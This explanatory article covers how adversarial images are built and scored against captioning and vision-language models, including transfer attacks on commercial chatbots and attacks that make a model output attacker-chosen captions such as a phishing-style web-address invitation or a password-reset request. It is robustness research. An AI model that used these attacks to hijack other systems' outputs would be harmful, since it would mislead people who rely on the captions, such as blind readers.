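# Measuring how adversarial images mislead image captioning models: human raters and automated substitutes

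## Captioning models, adversarial images and what robustness means

An image captioning model is a program that describes images in ordinary language, for example "a cat is sitting on a window sill". Most captioning is now done by vision-language models, language models that also accept images. People use the captions to describe pictures to blind readers, to search photo collections, and to pass visual information to software that handles only text. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or selected so that a model describes it wrongly, although a person still recognises what it shows. A captioning model is robust to the extent that its captions stay correct on such images.

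It is hard to measure how often adversarial images mislead captioning models, because a caption is free text and someone has to judge whether it is wrong. In early tests of commercial systems, people read every caption, which kept the samples small. Researchers have since automated much of this work, which raises the separate question of whether the programs' judgments match human ones. Any count of failures also depends on how captioning models go wrong, which depends on how they work.

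### From pixels to words

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first part of a captioning model, the image encoder, turns this grid into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. Many models use the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts so that a picture and a fitting description have similar vectors. A small connecting layer converts the vectors into the format a language model uses for input words. The language model, or decoder, then writes the caption. LLaVA, an open vision-language model common in this research, connects CLIP to a language model named Vicuna.

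The decoder writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). Let x be the image, p the instruction, such as "Provide a short caption for this image", and y₁ to y_T the words of the caption. The probability of the whole caption is then a product of one probability per word:

$$P(y \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, p)$$

The language model never receives the pixels, so the image enters this formula only through the encoder's vectors. If the vectors for an image of a cat are closer to those for a bear, no later step can check them against the image. Each word also depends on the words before it, so a caption that starts wrong tends to continue in a way that fits the error. In one published example, a version of LLaVA described a clean (unaltered) image as a cat on a window sill and its adversarial version as a black bear walking on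 a log. The second caption is as fluent as the first, and a reader without the picture would have no reason to doubt it.

That example comes from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026). They also measured how much of the problem begins in the encoder by comparing its vectors for clean images and their adversarial versions. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was as low as 0.53 with ordinary CLIP, but stayed near 0.95 in a model built on a hardened encoder, which its developers had trained on adversarial images.

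In a second experiment, Malik and colleagues put two encoders side by side in the same model. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions that people wrote. Higher scores are better. When the images were slightly altered, a hardened encoder alone scored 93.21. Adding ordinary CLIP next to it lowered the score to 18.07, close to the 12.35 of CLIP alone. The language model could not use the hardened encoder to recover the right description.

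### Small changes to many pixels

The usual way to make an adversarial image is to change a great many pixels by very little. Call the list of changes δ, with one entry for every colour value in the image. Researchers then impose the constraint

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any colour value in the image, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Researchers usually rescale colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. With a budget of 16/255, each colour value can change by at most 16 steps on the original scale, or about 6% of the range, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. With a budget of 4/255, it would stay between 116 and 124.

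An attacker can change every color value in an image at once, but each only slightly. The LLaVA encoder in the 2026 study takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which gives the attacker 338,688 values to adjust.

The budget stands in for the part of the definition that concerns people. It limits the size of the change but doesn't measure whether a person would notice it. At 4/255 most people would see no difference, while 16/255 can add faint grain to a plain area such as a sky. Neither is likely to stop anyone from recognising a cat, but that is an assumption, and an evaluator who wants to be sure has to show the altered images to people.

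### Photographs that nobody altered

Some adversarial images are ordinary, unaltered photographs that mislead models because the object is in an unusual place, partly hidden, or surrounded by clutter. The best-known collection of these, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 photographs from 200 object classes. It includes only photographs that ResNet-50, an older image classifier, got wrong with less than 15% confidence in the correct class. Human accuracy on the collection is about 90%.

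Both numbers matter when such images are used as a test. The photographs were selected to fool one type of model, so they are adversarial for that type but may be easy for a newer one. And if people get about one image in ten wrong, roughly 750 of the photographs probably do not meet the definition.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A and on two other kinds of image that involve no hidden pixel changes. Some showed objects with misleading words on them, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Others were generated pictures of animals in odd circumstances, such as in fog or wearing clothes. Ordinary CLIP classified only 38.25% of those animals correctly.

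Jia and colleagues found that the hardened versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. The hardened models averaged 34.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on a set of photographs with misleading labels. The researchers suggest that training against small pixel changes does not help with naturally occurring difficulties and can even make models worse at handling them.

Jia and colleagues did not test captioning, and they mostly attached separate task-specific components to frozen encoders, which they acknowledge may not reflect how a complete system behaves. Some evidence from captioning is consistent with their findings, though. Malik and colleagues added artificial fog to photographs and found that, between the lightest and heaviest settings, CIDEr scores fell by about 14% with ordinary CLIP and about 84% with FARE, one of the hardening methods that Jia and colleagues also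 tested. Fog is cruder than a misleading photograph, and nobody chose the images to fool a model. Still, calling an encoder "robust" without naming the kind of image can be seriously misleading.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In an untargeted attack, any wrong caption counts as a success, so a cat could be described as a bear or a fish. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the caption in advance and succeeds only if the model produces it. Show-and-Fool, an early attack on captioning models, also allowed a weaker goal, in which the attacker asks for particular keywords and leaves the rest of the sentence open.

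Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones but much easier to score, because a program can search the captions for the attacker's text. It can then report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial images whose captions meet the stated criterion of failure. An untargeted attack succeeds if the caption is wrong, so there is no fixed string to search for.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. An attacker with full access to a model, including its internal parameters, can tailor the image to it. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep those parameters private, so an outsider has to make the image using another model and hope that it also works on the intended one. Researchers attacked Google's chatbot Bard in this way in 2023. Such a transfer test measures how much of the image's effect on the first model carries over to the second.

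Whether adversarial images made on one model mislead another depends heavily on the models' encoders. Malik and colleagues made adversarial images on versions of LLaVA with different encoders, tested the versions on each other's images, and compared the CIDEr scores at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Images made on the ordinary CLIP version cut that version's score to 1.95, but the FARE version still scored 114.07 on them, within a few points of its score on clean images. Images made on the FARE version cut the CLIP version's score from about 126 to 44.90.

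Within the CLIP family, the attacks transferred mostly in one direction, although Malik and colleagues summarize the results as high transferability. All the versions used the same language model, but this did little to help the attacks transfer. A low failure rate in a transfer test may therefore only mean that the images were made using a source model whose attacks transfer poorly.

### Labels and captions

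Much of the older research on adversarial images deals with classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Each photograph has a correct label, so a program can count failures by comparing that label with the model's. A test on many thousands of images therefore takes almost no human time.

Jia and colleagues studied three tasks in which a model's output can be compared with a reference answer. They scored classification against the correct label, answers to questions about an image against stored answers, and outlines of objects against stored outlines. Having these references makes it feasible to test 22 models on several sets of images.

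A photograph has no single correct caption. "A cat on a window sill", "a pet looking outside" and "an animal indoors" might all be true of the same picture, yet they share hardly any words. Models can also differ without an attack. For the clean photograph of the cat, the caption from the FARE version of LLaVA placed the animal on a window sill, while the caption from another version placed it on a table. One of these may be a mistake, or the surface may pass for either, and deciding which requires looking at the picture.

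Unlike a label, a caption can also be partly wrong. In another example from Malik and colleagues, two versions of LLaVA described a clean image as a piece of cake on a white plate. Given the adversarial image, one described a burrito on a white napkin and the other a piece of food on a napkin. The burrito is plainly an error. The second caption is wrong about the napkin, but "a piece of food" is true of cake, so it is not obvious whether the attack succeeded. A person or a program has to read the caption and apply a rule to decide.

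### A current result in full

The 2026 study by Malik, Naseer and Khan illustrates what researchers can measure today. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which pairs an image encoder with a version of Vicuna with about 7 billion parameters, and swapped in different encoders. The attacker had full access to the model. For untargeted attacks, they used 500 randomly chosen images from each of COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with several reference captions per image.

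The hardened encoders differ in their training. FARE and Sim-CLIP are ordinary CLIP encoders trained further on adversarial images, with their vectors kept close to the originals so that they still work with existing models. The hardened ViT-B/16 was trained only on labelled photographs. AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L were trained on adversarial images much earlier and in far larger numbers, using image and text pairs from the web. AdvXL-G was then trained further on labelled photographs.

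The table below shows CIDEr scores on COCO. The last two columns use the same budget, but the last uses a stronger attack, which draws on several reference captions and retries the images on which the first attempt failed.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
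| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| Hardened ViT-B/16 | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |

(The two-encoder and transfer experiments used versions of LLaVA that had a different final stage of training, so their scores differ a little from these.)

Ordinary CLIP writes the best or nearly the best captions on clean images, but its score collapses under attack even at a budget of 4/255. AdvXLCLIP-L scores about one point lower on clean images and keeps most of its score at that budget. In the last two columns, FARE's score falls from 48.55 to 17.91 at the same budget because the attack improved. A robustness figure therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and it is best read as an upper bound on the model's robustness because the next attack may lower it further.

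Measured robustness can depend just as much on what the attacker knows. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to incoming images, ordinary CLIP recovered to levels comparable with the hardened encoders, even against an attacker who anticipated noise. They caution that the noise does not protect against an attacker who fully knows the defence.

The targeted attacks used 25 COCO images and three target captions: an invitation to visit a web address, a request to reset a password, and an insult. With ordinary CLIP, the success rate approached 100% at budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. FARE partly resisted the attacks at 4/255, but at 8/255 they were again "largely successful". The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks and still produced good captions.

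*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead author, reports exact counts for a similar test. It also used 25 images and three target captions, for 75 attempts at each perturbation budget. Ordinary CLIP produced the attacker's text in all 75 attempts at each of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. FARE produced it in none of the attempts at 2/255 and 4/255, and in 12% of them at 8/255.

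The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with "largely successful". The researchers retrained FARE to accept larger images for the 2026 study and warn that its results may differ from earlier ones as a result, so the 2025 percentages should not be assumed to hold for the later study. The samples are also small. If the 75 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, but they are not independent because they reuse the same 25 images.

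In the 2025 figures, 88% of attempts at 8/255 failed to make the FARE version produce the attacker's chosen text. But the average CIDEr score on those adversarial images was 53.9, down from 93.7 at 2/255, while the best hardened model in the same test stayed at 109.58. So many of the targeted attacks counted as failures probably still damaged the caption, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

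Malik and colleagues used another measure for a transfer test at 16/255. They asked each model for a detailed description of 100 images and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, decide whether each description correctly identified the main object. The changed caption for the cake, "a piece of food on a napkin", might pass or fail depending on how strictly GPT-4 interpreted "identified". A search for the attacker's text would not count this caption as an error, while a comparison with reference captions would lower its score for every word they do not share. Researchers therefore have to decide which caption errors count before they can measure how often adversarial images mislead a captioning model.

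## Deciding when a caption counts as wrong

*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents Show-and-Fool, which its developers believed to be the first attack on captioning models. They avoided having to define a wrong caption by using targeted attacks, so a program could check the captions for the text the attacker had chosen.

### Checking for a fixed target

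Chen and colleagues used two success tests. In one, the model's caption had to match a target caption exactly. In the other, it had to contain all of the one, two or three target keywords, in any order. They attacked the captioning model Show-and-Tell, using 1,000 random photographs from COCO for each experiment. The target captions and keywords came from captions that Show-and-Tell had written for other photographs, so the model was able to produce them.

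The attack produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of the images. When the target was one, two or three keywords, it succeeded on 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of the images, respectively.

These tests needed no raters because the target described a different photograph and was almost certainly false of the one under attack. Single keywords are less reliable evidence that a caption is wrong. One published example used "meat", "white" and "topped", and many true captions contain "white".

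Exact tests also miss partial successes. When the three-keyword attack failed, the captions still contained about 1.5 of the three keywords on average. When Chen and colleagues showed their images to a second captioning model, they measured how similar its captions were to the targets instead of requiring exact matches, since two models may describe even a clean image in different words.

Many current attacks are designed to make the model describe a second image rather than produce a fixed sentence. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an attack of this type. A caption can come close to describing the second image without repeating any particular sentence, so the evaluator has to decide how close it must be to count as a success.

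### Four criteria of failure

**The main subject is wrong.** This rule tests whether the model recognised what the photograph mainly shows. It is quick to apply, and raters used a version of it in the 2023 study of Bard. It does not count wrong colours, numbers, actions or places, or invented objects in the background. It also requires deciding what the main subject is, which is not obvious for a photograph of a child eating cake. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) criticises earlier studies for this, arguing that an unclear "semantic main object" introduces human bias and makes results hard to reproduce.

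A stricter rule counts a caption as wrong if any statement in it is false. An evaluator needs this rule to know whether a blind reader could rely on the whole caption. The rule ignores omissions, so a vague but true caption such as "an animal outdoors" passes. It also treats misidentifying a napkin as seriously as misidentifying an animal. Longer captions are more likely to fail because they contain more statements. If each statement had an independent 3% chance of being false, a caption with two statements would fail about 6% of the time and one with twenty about 46%.

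A caption can be counted as wrong when **the attacker's target caption or keywords appear in it**. This measures how far the attacker controls the output but ignores any other damage to the caption. The result depends heavily on how much of the target must appear. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), each image has three keywords, and the same attack on GPT-4o scores 92.0% if one keyword is enough, 76.0% if two are required and 27.0% if all three are.

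A similarity score needs a cut-off too. On a scale from 0 to 1, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* counts an attack as successful if it scores above 0.3, while *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a cut-off of 0.7.

A caption can be counted as wrong if it is worse than the model's caption for the clean image. This criterion excludes errors the model makes without the attack, such as naming the wrong breed of dog in both captions, but includes captions that have only become vaguer. Raters need the option to call a tie, because if they have to choose between two equally good captions, they will call the adversarial one worse about half the time.

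Some researchers measure whether the caption differs from the model's caption for the clean image, which is easier to automate but counts a harmless rewording as damage. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using reference answers, where they exist, in place of the model's own answers. The paper also reports that M-Attack, an existing method, averaged 14.08% success on four open models for targeted attacks and 42.58% for untargeted ones.

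### One photograph under every rule

Suppose an evaluator has a photograph of a golden retriever running along a beach, and the model captions it correctly. Five different attacks each produce an altered version, and the model responds to them as follows:

- Correct: "A golden retriever runs along a beach."
- Vague: "An animal outdoors."
- Wrong breed: "A poodle runs along a beach."
- Wrong animal: "A horse runs along a beach."
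- Refusal: "I can't describe this image."

The attacker wanted the caption "A brown horse runs along a beach", with the keywords "brown", "horse" and "beach". The table marks which responses count as successful attacks.

| Rule | Correct | Vague | Wrong breed | Wrong animal | Refusal | Success rate | Refusal left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject is wrong | | | | ✓ | | 20% | 25% |
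| Any statement is false | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 40% | 50% |
| Exact target caption | | | | | | 0% | 0% |
| At least one keyword | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 60% | 75% |
| All three keywords | | | | | | 0% | 0% |
| Worse than clean caption | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% | 75% |

The success rate for the same five responses ranges from 0% to 80%, depending on the rule. The one-keyword rule counts even the correct caption as a successful attack, because it mentions the beach, which is also in the clean image. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing only keywords that don't apply to the clean image.

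Small changes in the rule's wording also change the rate. The first row takes "dog" as the right answer and counts only captions that name the wrong subject. If the right answer were "golden retriever", the poodle caption would also count as wrong, and the rate would be 40%. If the rule were "fails to identify the dog", the horse caption, the vague caption and the refusal would all count, and the rate would be 60%.

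### What to divide by

The attack success rate is a fraction, and its denominator is another choice. Let N be the number of adversarial images. For image i, let fᵢ = 1 if the caption meets the criterion of failure, cᵢ = 1 if the model captioned the clean image correctly, and rᵢ = 1 if the model refused to describe the adversarial image. Each is otherwise 0. The three usual rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

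$$\text{ASR}_{\text{correct before}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i f_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{not refused}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-r_i) f_i}{\sum_i (1-r_i)}$$

In a hypothetical test, a model captions 80 of 100 photographs correctly before the attack. Under attack, it gets 24 of those 80 wrong and refuses to caption 10. Of the other 20, it still gets 18 wrong but gets 2 right. The rate of wrong captions is 42% (42 of 100) across all images, 30% (24 of 80) across those captioned correctly before the attack, and about 47% (42 of 90) across those the model did not refuse.

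If an untargeted attack's success rate is calculated over all images, it includes mistakes the model was already making. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a study of image classifiers, therefore divides untargeted successes by the number of images classified correctly before the attack. For targeted attacks it divides by all images, which is reasonable because a model rarely produces a randomly chosen target by accident.

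Another option is to report the change in performance, as *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does for untargeted attacks on a model that locates objects in images. In the example of 100 images, the share of wrong captions rises by 22 percentage points, from 20% to 42%, because 24 captions become wrong and 2 become right.

Restricting the denominator can shrink the sample drastically. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed misleading printed labels in a simulated home and tested whether a robot picked up the wrong object. They kept only 59 of 1,199 task episodes, those in which they could attribute a failure to the labels rather than to the robot's existing limitations. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). With so few episodes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 78%. The result also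 may not carry over to the tasks they left out.

This restriction also complicates comparisons between models. A weak model may caption only the easy photographs correctly, so its rate is measured on an easier set than a strong model's. The evaluator can avoid this by using only photographs that every model captioned correctly.

Refusals need their own rule. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists refusal as a wrong behaviour of Bard, along with misdescription and "blindness". *Attack Bard*, the project page of the 2023 Bard study, gives refusals a separate column. In the example above, counting refusals as failures would raise the rate for all images from 42% to 52%.

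Leaving out refusals is risky, because an attack on a model that refused 95 images and described 5 correctly would have a success rate of zero. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), a paper on classifiers, penalizes rejections separately from errors. For captions, the simplest solution is probably to report wrong captions and refusals as separate shares of all images, with the refusal rate on clean images for comparison.

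### Several attacks and several answers

Evaluators often try more than one attack on each image. Let fᵢⱼ = 1 if attack j succeeds on image i, and let J be the number of attacks. They can then report the average, the strongest single attack, or the worst case for each image:

$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{NJ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} f_{ij}$$

$$\text{Strongest attack} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{ij}$$

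$$\text{Worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j f_{ij}$$

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses two images and two attacks to show how the average, the strongest attack and the worst case differ. The first attack fools the model only on the first image, and the second only on the second. The average success rate and the strongest attack's success rate are both 50%, but an attacker who can try both attacks will succeed on every image, so the worst-case rate is 100%. With n images and n attacks that each fool the model on a different image, the strongest attack succeeds on only 1/n of the images, while the worst-case rate stays at 100%.

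Goodfellow recommends the worst case for claims about robustness, as does *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The average instead measures how often a typical attempt works. If a caption counts as wrong when any statement in it is false, the five attacks on the dog photograph have an average success rate of 40% and a worst case of 100%. Adding attacks can raise the worst case but not lower it, so a comparison between models is fair only if each faces the same set.

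Repeated answers raise a similar problem. Many models choose words partly at random and may caption the same image differently each time. If each caption has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong caption in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a model with a 1% chance of error on each attempt has about a 60% chance of making at least one error in 90 independent attempts, although it is no more likely to err on any one of them. The paper also warns that picking the best of many responses can amplify a scorer's false alarms. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of acceptable captions and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of flagging at least one of ten acceptable captions.

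Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. The first attack's 89% success rate was based on the best of 392 responses per request, while the second's 31% was based on a single response. In their own experiments, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% across most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness of the model's output.

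It often makes sense to score captions by the worst case over attacks and the average over sampled captions, because an attacker can try several altered images and keep the best one, while a person using the captions usually sees only one answer. For models with random output, Goodfellow similarly suggests choosing the altered image that works best on average over repeated calls. The final rate should come from fresh captions of that image, since the captions used to select it will tend to overstate its effect.

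### Fixing the rules before the results

An evaluator who sees the results first can choose, even unintentionally, the definition that makes an attack look strong or a defence look good. In the dog example, the choice of definition alone could give results from 0% to 80%, before any choice of denominator or aggregation. Before running the test, the evaluator should therefore write down the criterion, the level of detail required ("dog" or "golden retriever"), the treatment of refusals, the denominator, and the number of attacks and sampled captions.

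Researchers also need to agree on these choices across studies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers on adversarial attacks report the success rate at a fixed perturbation budget and others report the median perturbation size, which makes their results hard to compare.

Chouldechova and colleagues, who had to run new experiments for their own analysis, found that such mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the original researchers kept very detailed records. For a captioning test, that means saving every caption, including those for clean images and failed attacks, so that someone who prefers another definition can recalculate the rate.

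## Robustness studies in which people judged the captions

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard on 100 adversarial images, and it got the main object wrong in 22 of them (*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, 2023). They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and in October they added GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. All four products have changed since then, so the figures describe only the 2023 versions.

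### The test of Bard

Dong and colleagues took photographs from NIPS17, a set of images used in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. To test whether attacks made on other models also worked on Bard, they used three openly available image encoders. They altered each photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that the encoders' vectors for it moved away from those for the original. They then gave Bard each altered image with the prompt "Describe this image" and counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong.

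On the clean photographs, Bard made no such errors and refused to describe one. On the adversarial versions, it made 22 errors and refused 5. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 15% to 31%. Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, and a stone castle as two men. In another published example, it described an ostrich walking across a dirt road as a group of people walking down a dirt road.

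A second attack used open vision-language models in place of the encoders and tried to make them produce a chosen sentence. Dong and colleagues preferred to target a specific sentence because a photograph has many correct descriptions, and if an attack suppresses one, the model can still give another. They scored the results by the same main-object rule, so the attack could succeed without Bard producing the chosen sentence. It succeeded on 10 images, and Bard refused once.

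The researchers also varied the number of encoders, but tested only 20 photographs, so each image counts for 5 percentage points. Images made with one encoder misled Bard at most once. Two encoders gave two or three successes, and all three gave four. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, used more models and reached success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The 22% success rate against Bard therefore depends considerably on the strength of the attacks available in 2023.

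The images that had misled Bard under the original prompt also misled it when the researchers reworded the prompt, for example by asking for "a brief description". The researchers give no separate rate for the reworded prompts.

### Refusals change the ranking

Dong and colleagues gave the images from the first attack, unchanged, to the other three chatbots. The first four columns of figures in the table below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

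| Chatbot | Clean: wrong | Clean: refused | Adversarial: wrong | Adversarial: refused | Wrong, among images answered | Wrong or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 1% | 22% | 5% | 23% (22 of 95) | 27% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 45% (45 of 100) | 45% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 1% | 26% | 30% | 37% (26 of 70) | 56% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 0% | 86% | 0% | 86% (86 of 100) | 86% |

Bard does best and ERNIE Bot worst in all three columns that measure failure under attack. The order of Bing Chat and GPT-4V depends on how refusals are counted. If only wrong captions count as failures, Bing Chat looks much more robust, with a failure rate of 26% compared with 45% for GPT-4V. The gap shrinks to 8 percentage points when each model is scored only on the images it answered. If refusals also count as failures, Bing Chat does worse, because it described the main object acceptably in only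 44 images, compared with 55 for GPT-4V.

The 37% error rate for Bing Chat covers only the 70 images it answered. Dong and colleagues say that it refused the other 30 because it detected noise in them, so those images may well have been more or less likely to mislead it. Had it answered all 100, its error rate could have been anywhere from 26% to 56%.

The column that matters depends on how the captions will be used. A blind reader who gets a refusal at least knows the description is missing, but one who gets a confident description of the wrong animal may not know it is wrong. For someone captioning a photo archive, a refusal and an error may be almost equally useless.

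In a different test of GPT-4V, two attacks had the same success rate but very different refusal rates. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023) used 200 images selected for difficulty and counted the answers that did not contain the image's label. The method of Dong and colleagues and a new attack with a budget of 64/255 both scored 30%. GPT-4V refused 16% of the images from the first attack and 48% of those from the second. The 30% must exclude refusals, since it is smaller than 48%, so the rates among answered images were about 36% and 58%.

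GPT-4V also refused 8% of the images in that test when they contained only random noise, whereas Dong and colleagues had recorded no refusals from it. The two tests used different selections of images, which may explain the difference, but a refusal rate measured on one set can't be assumed for another.

### Who judged the captions

Dong and colleagues do not say who judged the chatbots' descriptions, how many judges there were, or whether the judges agreed with each other. They name no program for the task, so people almost certainly did it, but readers cannot assess the published rates without these details.

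This matters because each image counts for one percentage point. Bard and Bing Chat differ by only four wrong captions, and a second reader who disagreed about a few borderline answers could close that gap. ERNIE Bot's published answers are in Chinese. If a different person read them, that could account for some of the difference between the chatbots, but it could hardly explain ERNIE Bot's rate of 86%.

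The stated rule also leaves room for disagreement about vague answers. Dong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V's rate is higher than Bing Chat's because GPT-4V gave vague descriptions of images that Bing Chat would have refused. But a vague but true answer does not count as a success under their rule. In their published examples, GPT-4V made clearer errors, describing a group of antelopes as hands and a snail as a face or figure. Without all 45 captions and the judgments on them, nobody can tell how many of the others were merely vague. Asking the chatbots to choose among class labels would avoid this problem.

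*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) later reversed the main-object rule, counting a success only if the description included the main object of the attacker's target. On 100 images, its attack succeeded against GPT-4V in 37% of cases, Google's Gemini in 17%, Microsoft's Copilot in 26% and ERNIE Bot in 58%. The same gap appears here, because the paper's definition of success does not specify whether a person or a program decided that the object was present. Its results for these products also have no column for refusals, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation above.

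### Crowdworkers judging answers

*VLATTACK* (2023) describes its raters much more fully, though they judged short answers to questions about images, not captions. The researchers attacked ViLT, a small model that answers such questions, and randomly sampled 650 of its answers after the attack. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The raters saw the original image and question with the model's answer, and chose "Definitely Correct", "Not Sure" or "Definitely Wrong". Three people judged each answer, and the majority choice became the result.

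The researchers did this for their own attack and for SSP, an older one:

| | SSP | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 413 (63.5%) | 307 (47.2%) |
| Not sure | 58 (8.9%) | 56 (8.6%) |
| Definitely wrong | 179 (27.5%) | 287 (44.2%) |
| Automated attack success rate | 50.36% | 78.05% |

Both the human ratings and the automated measure show that the new attack is stronger, but the share of captions that raters called definitely wrong is only a little over half the automated success rate in both columns. Counting every "Not Sure" as a failure raises the human figures to 36.5% and 52.8%, still well below the automated rates.

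An evaluator with only the automated figure would have concluded that the new attack ruins about three answers in four, but raters were sure of an error in fewer than half. A likely reason for the gap is that the automated measure counts an attack as successful whenever the answer no longer matches the expected one. It would count "sofa" in place of "couch" as a success, though a person would call that answer correct. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the raters saw only a sample.

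With three raters and three options, each rater can choose a different option, leaving no majority to report. VLATTACK can change words in the question as well as pixels in the image, whereas SSP changes only the image. The 44.2% therefore reflects the combined effect of both kinds of change, and it would probably be lower for image changes alone.

### Marking answers by hand

In the summer of 2023, Qin, Ji and colleagues tested Bard on a few pictures in each of 15 situations, including camouflaged animals, rain, medical scans and satellite photographs, for *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* They published Bard's answers with ticks and crosses next to particular statements. They did not attempt large-scale measurement because they had no way to send Bard images automatically.

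One of the 15 situations is called "adversarial sample", but nobody altered or selected its four images to mislead Bard or any other particular model. They come from Tiny-ImageNet-C, a collection of small photographs degraded with common faults such as noise and blur. Qin and colleagues judged that Bard failed on all four, which is some evidence that it coped badly with poor images. The result provides very little evidence about deliberate attacks, and four images are too few to estimate a failure rate.

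Their marking is more useful than their sample because they marked each statement separately. When Bard described an aircraft as a British Aerospace 146-300, they ticked "British Aerospace 146" but put a cross against the variant, which should have been 146-200. This answer would pass under the main-object rule but fail under a rule that rejects any false statement. The separate marks keep enough information to apply either rule later.

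Qin and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, as when Bard replied that it could not process the file for three of the four medical images. Dong and colleagues would have put those replies in a separate column, so the two studies defined failure differently even though they tested the same chatbot in the same year.

### Checking that the image still shows the same thing

An altered image is adversarial only if people still recognise its content. If people see a dog in an altered photograph of a horse, "a dog in a field" is a reasonable caption. Evaluators call such images invalid, and people have to identify them as a separate task from judging the captions.

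Caption ratings depend on which version of the image the raters see. *VLATTACK* showed them the original. If the original shows a horse, a rater who sees it will mark "a dog" as wrong, while a rater who sees only the altered version may mark it as correct. Showing the original gives more consistent scores, but every invalid image then counts as the model's mistake unless someone has also checked the altered images.

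Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran such a check for a classifier in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their best model, trained on adversarial images, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack.

Three members of the research team then each classified those 2,629 altered images and their clean versions, or 5,258 images per person. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They saw each altered image before its clean version so that the clean one would not reveal the answer. GPT-4 also classified the altered images, as a fourth opinion.

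Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. A single correct answer without high confidence was not enough because, with ten classes, some correct answers are lucky guesses. By this rule, 1,902 of the images that had fooled the model were valid and 727 (about 28%) were invalid.

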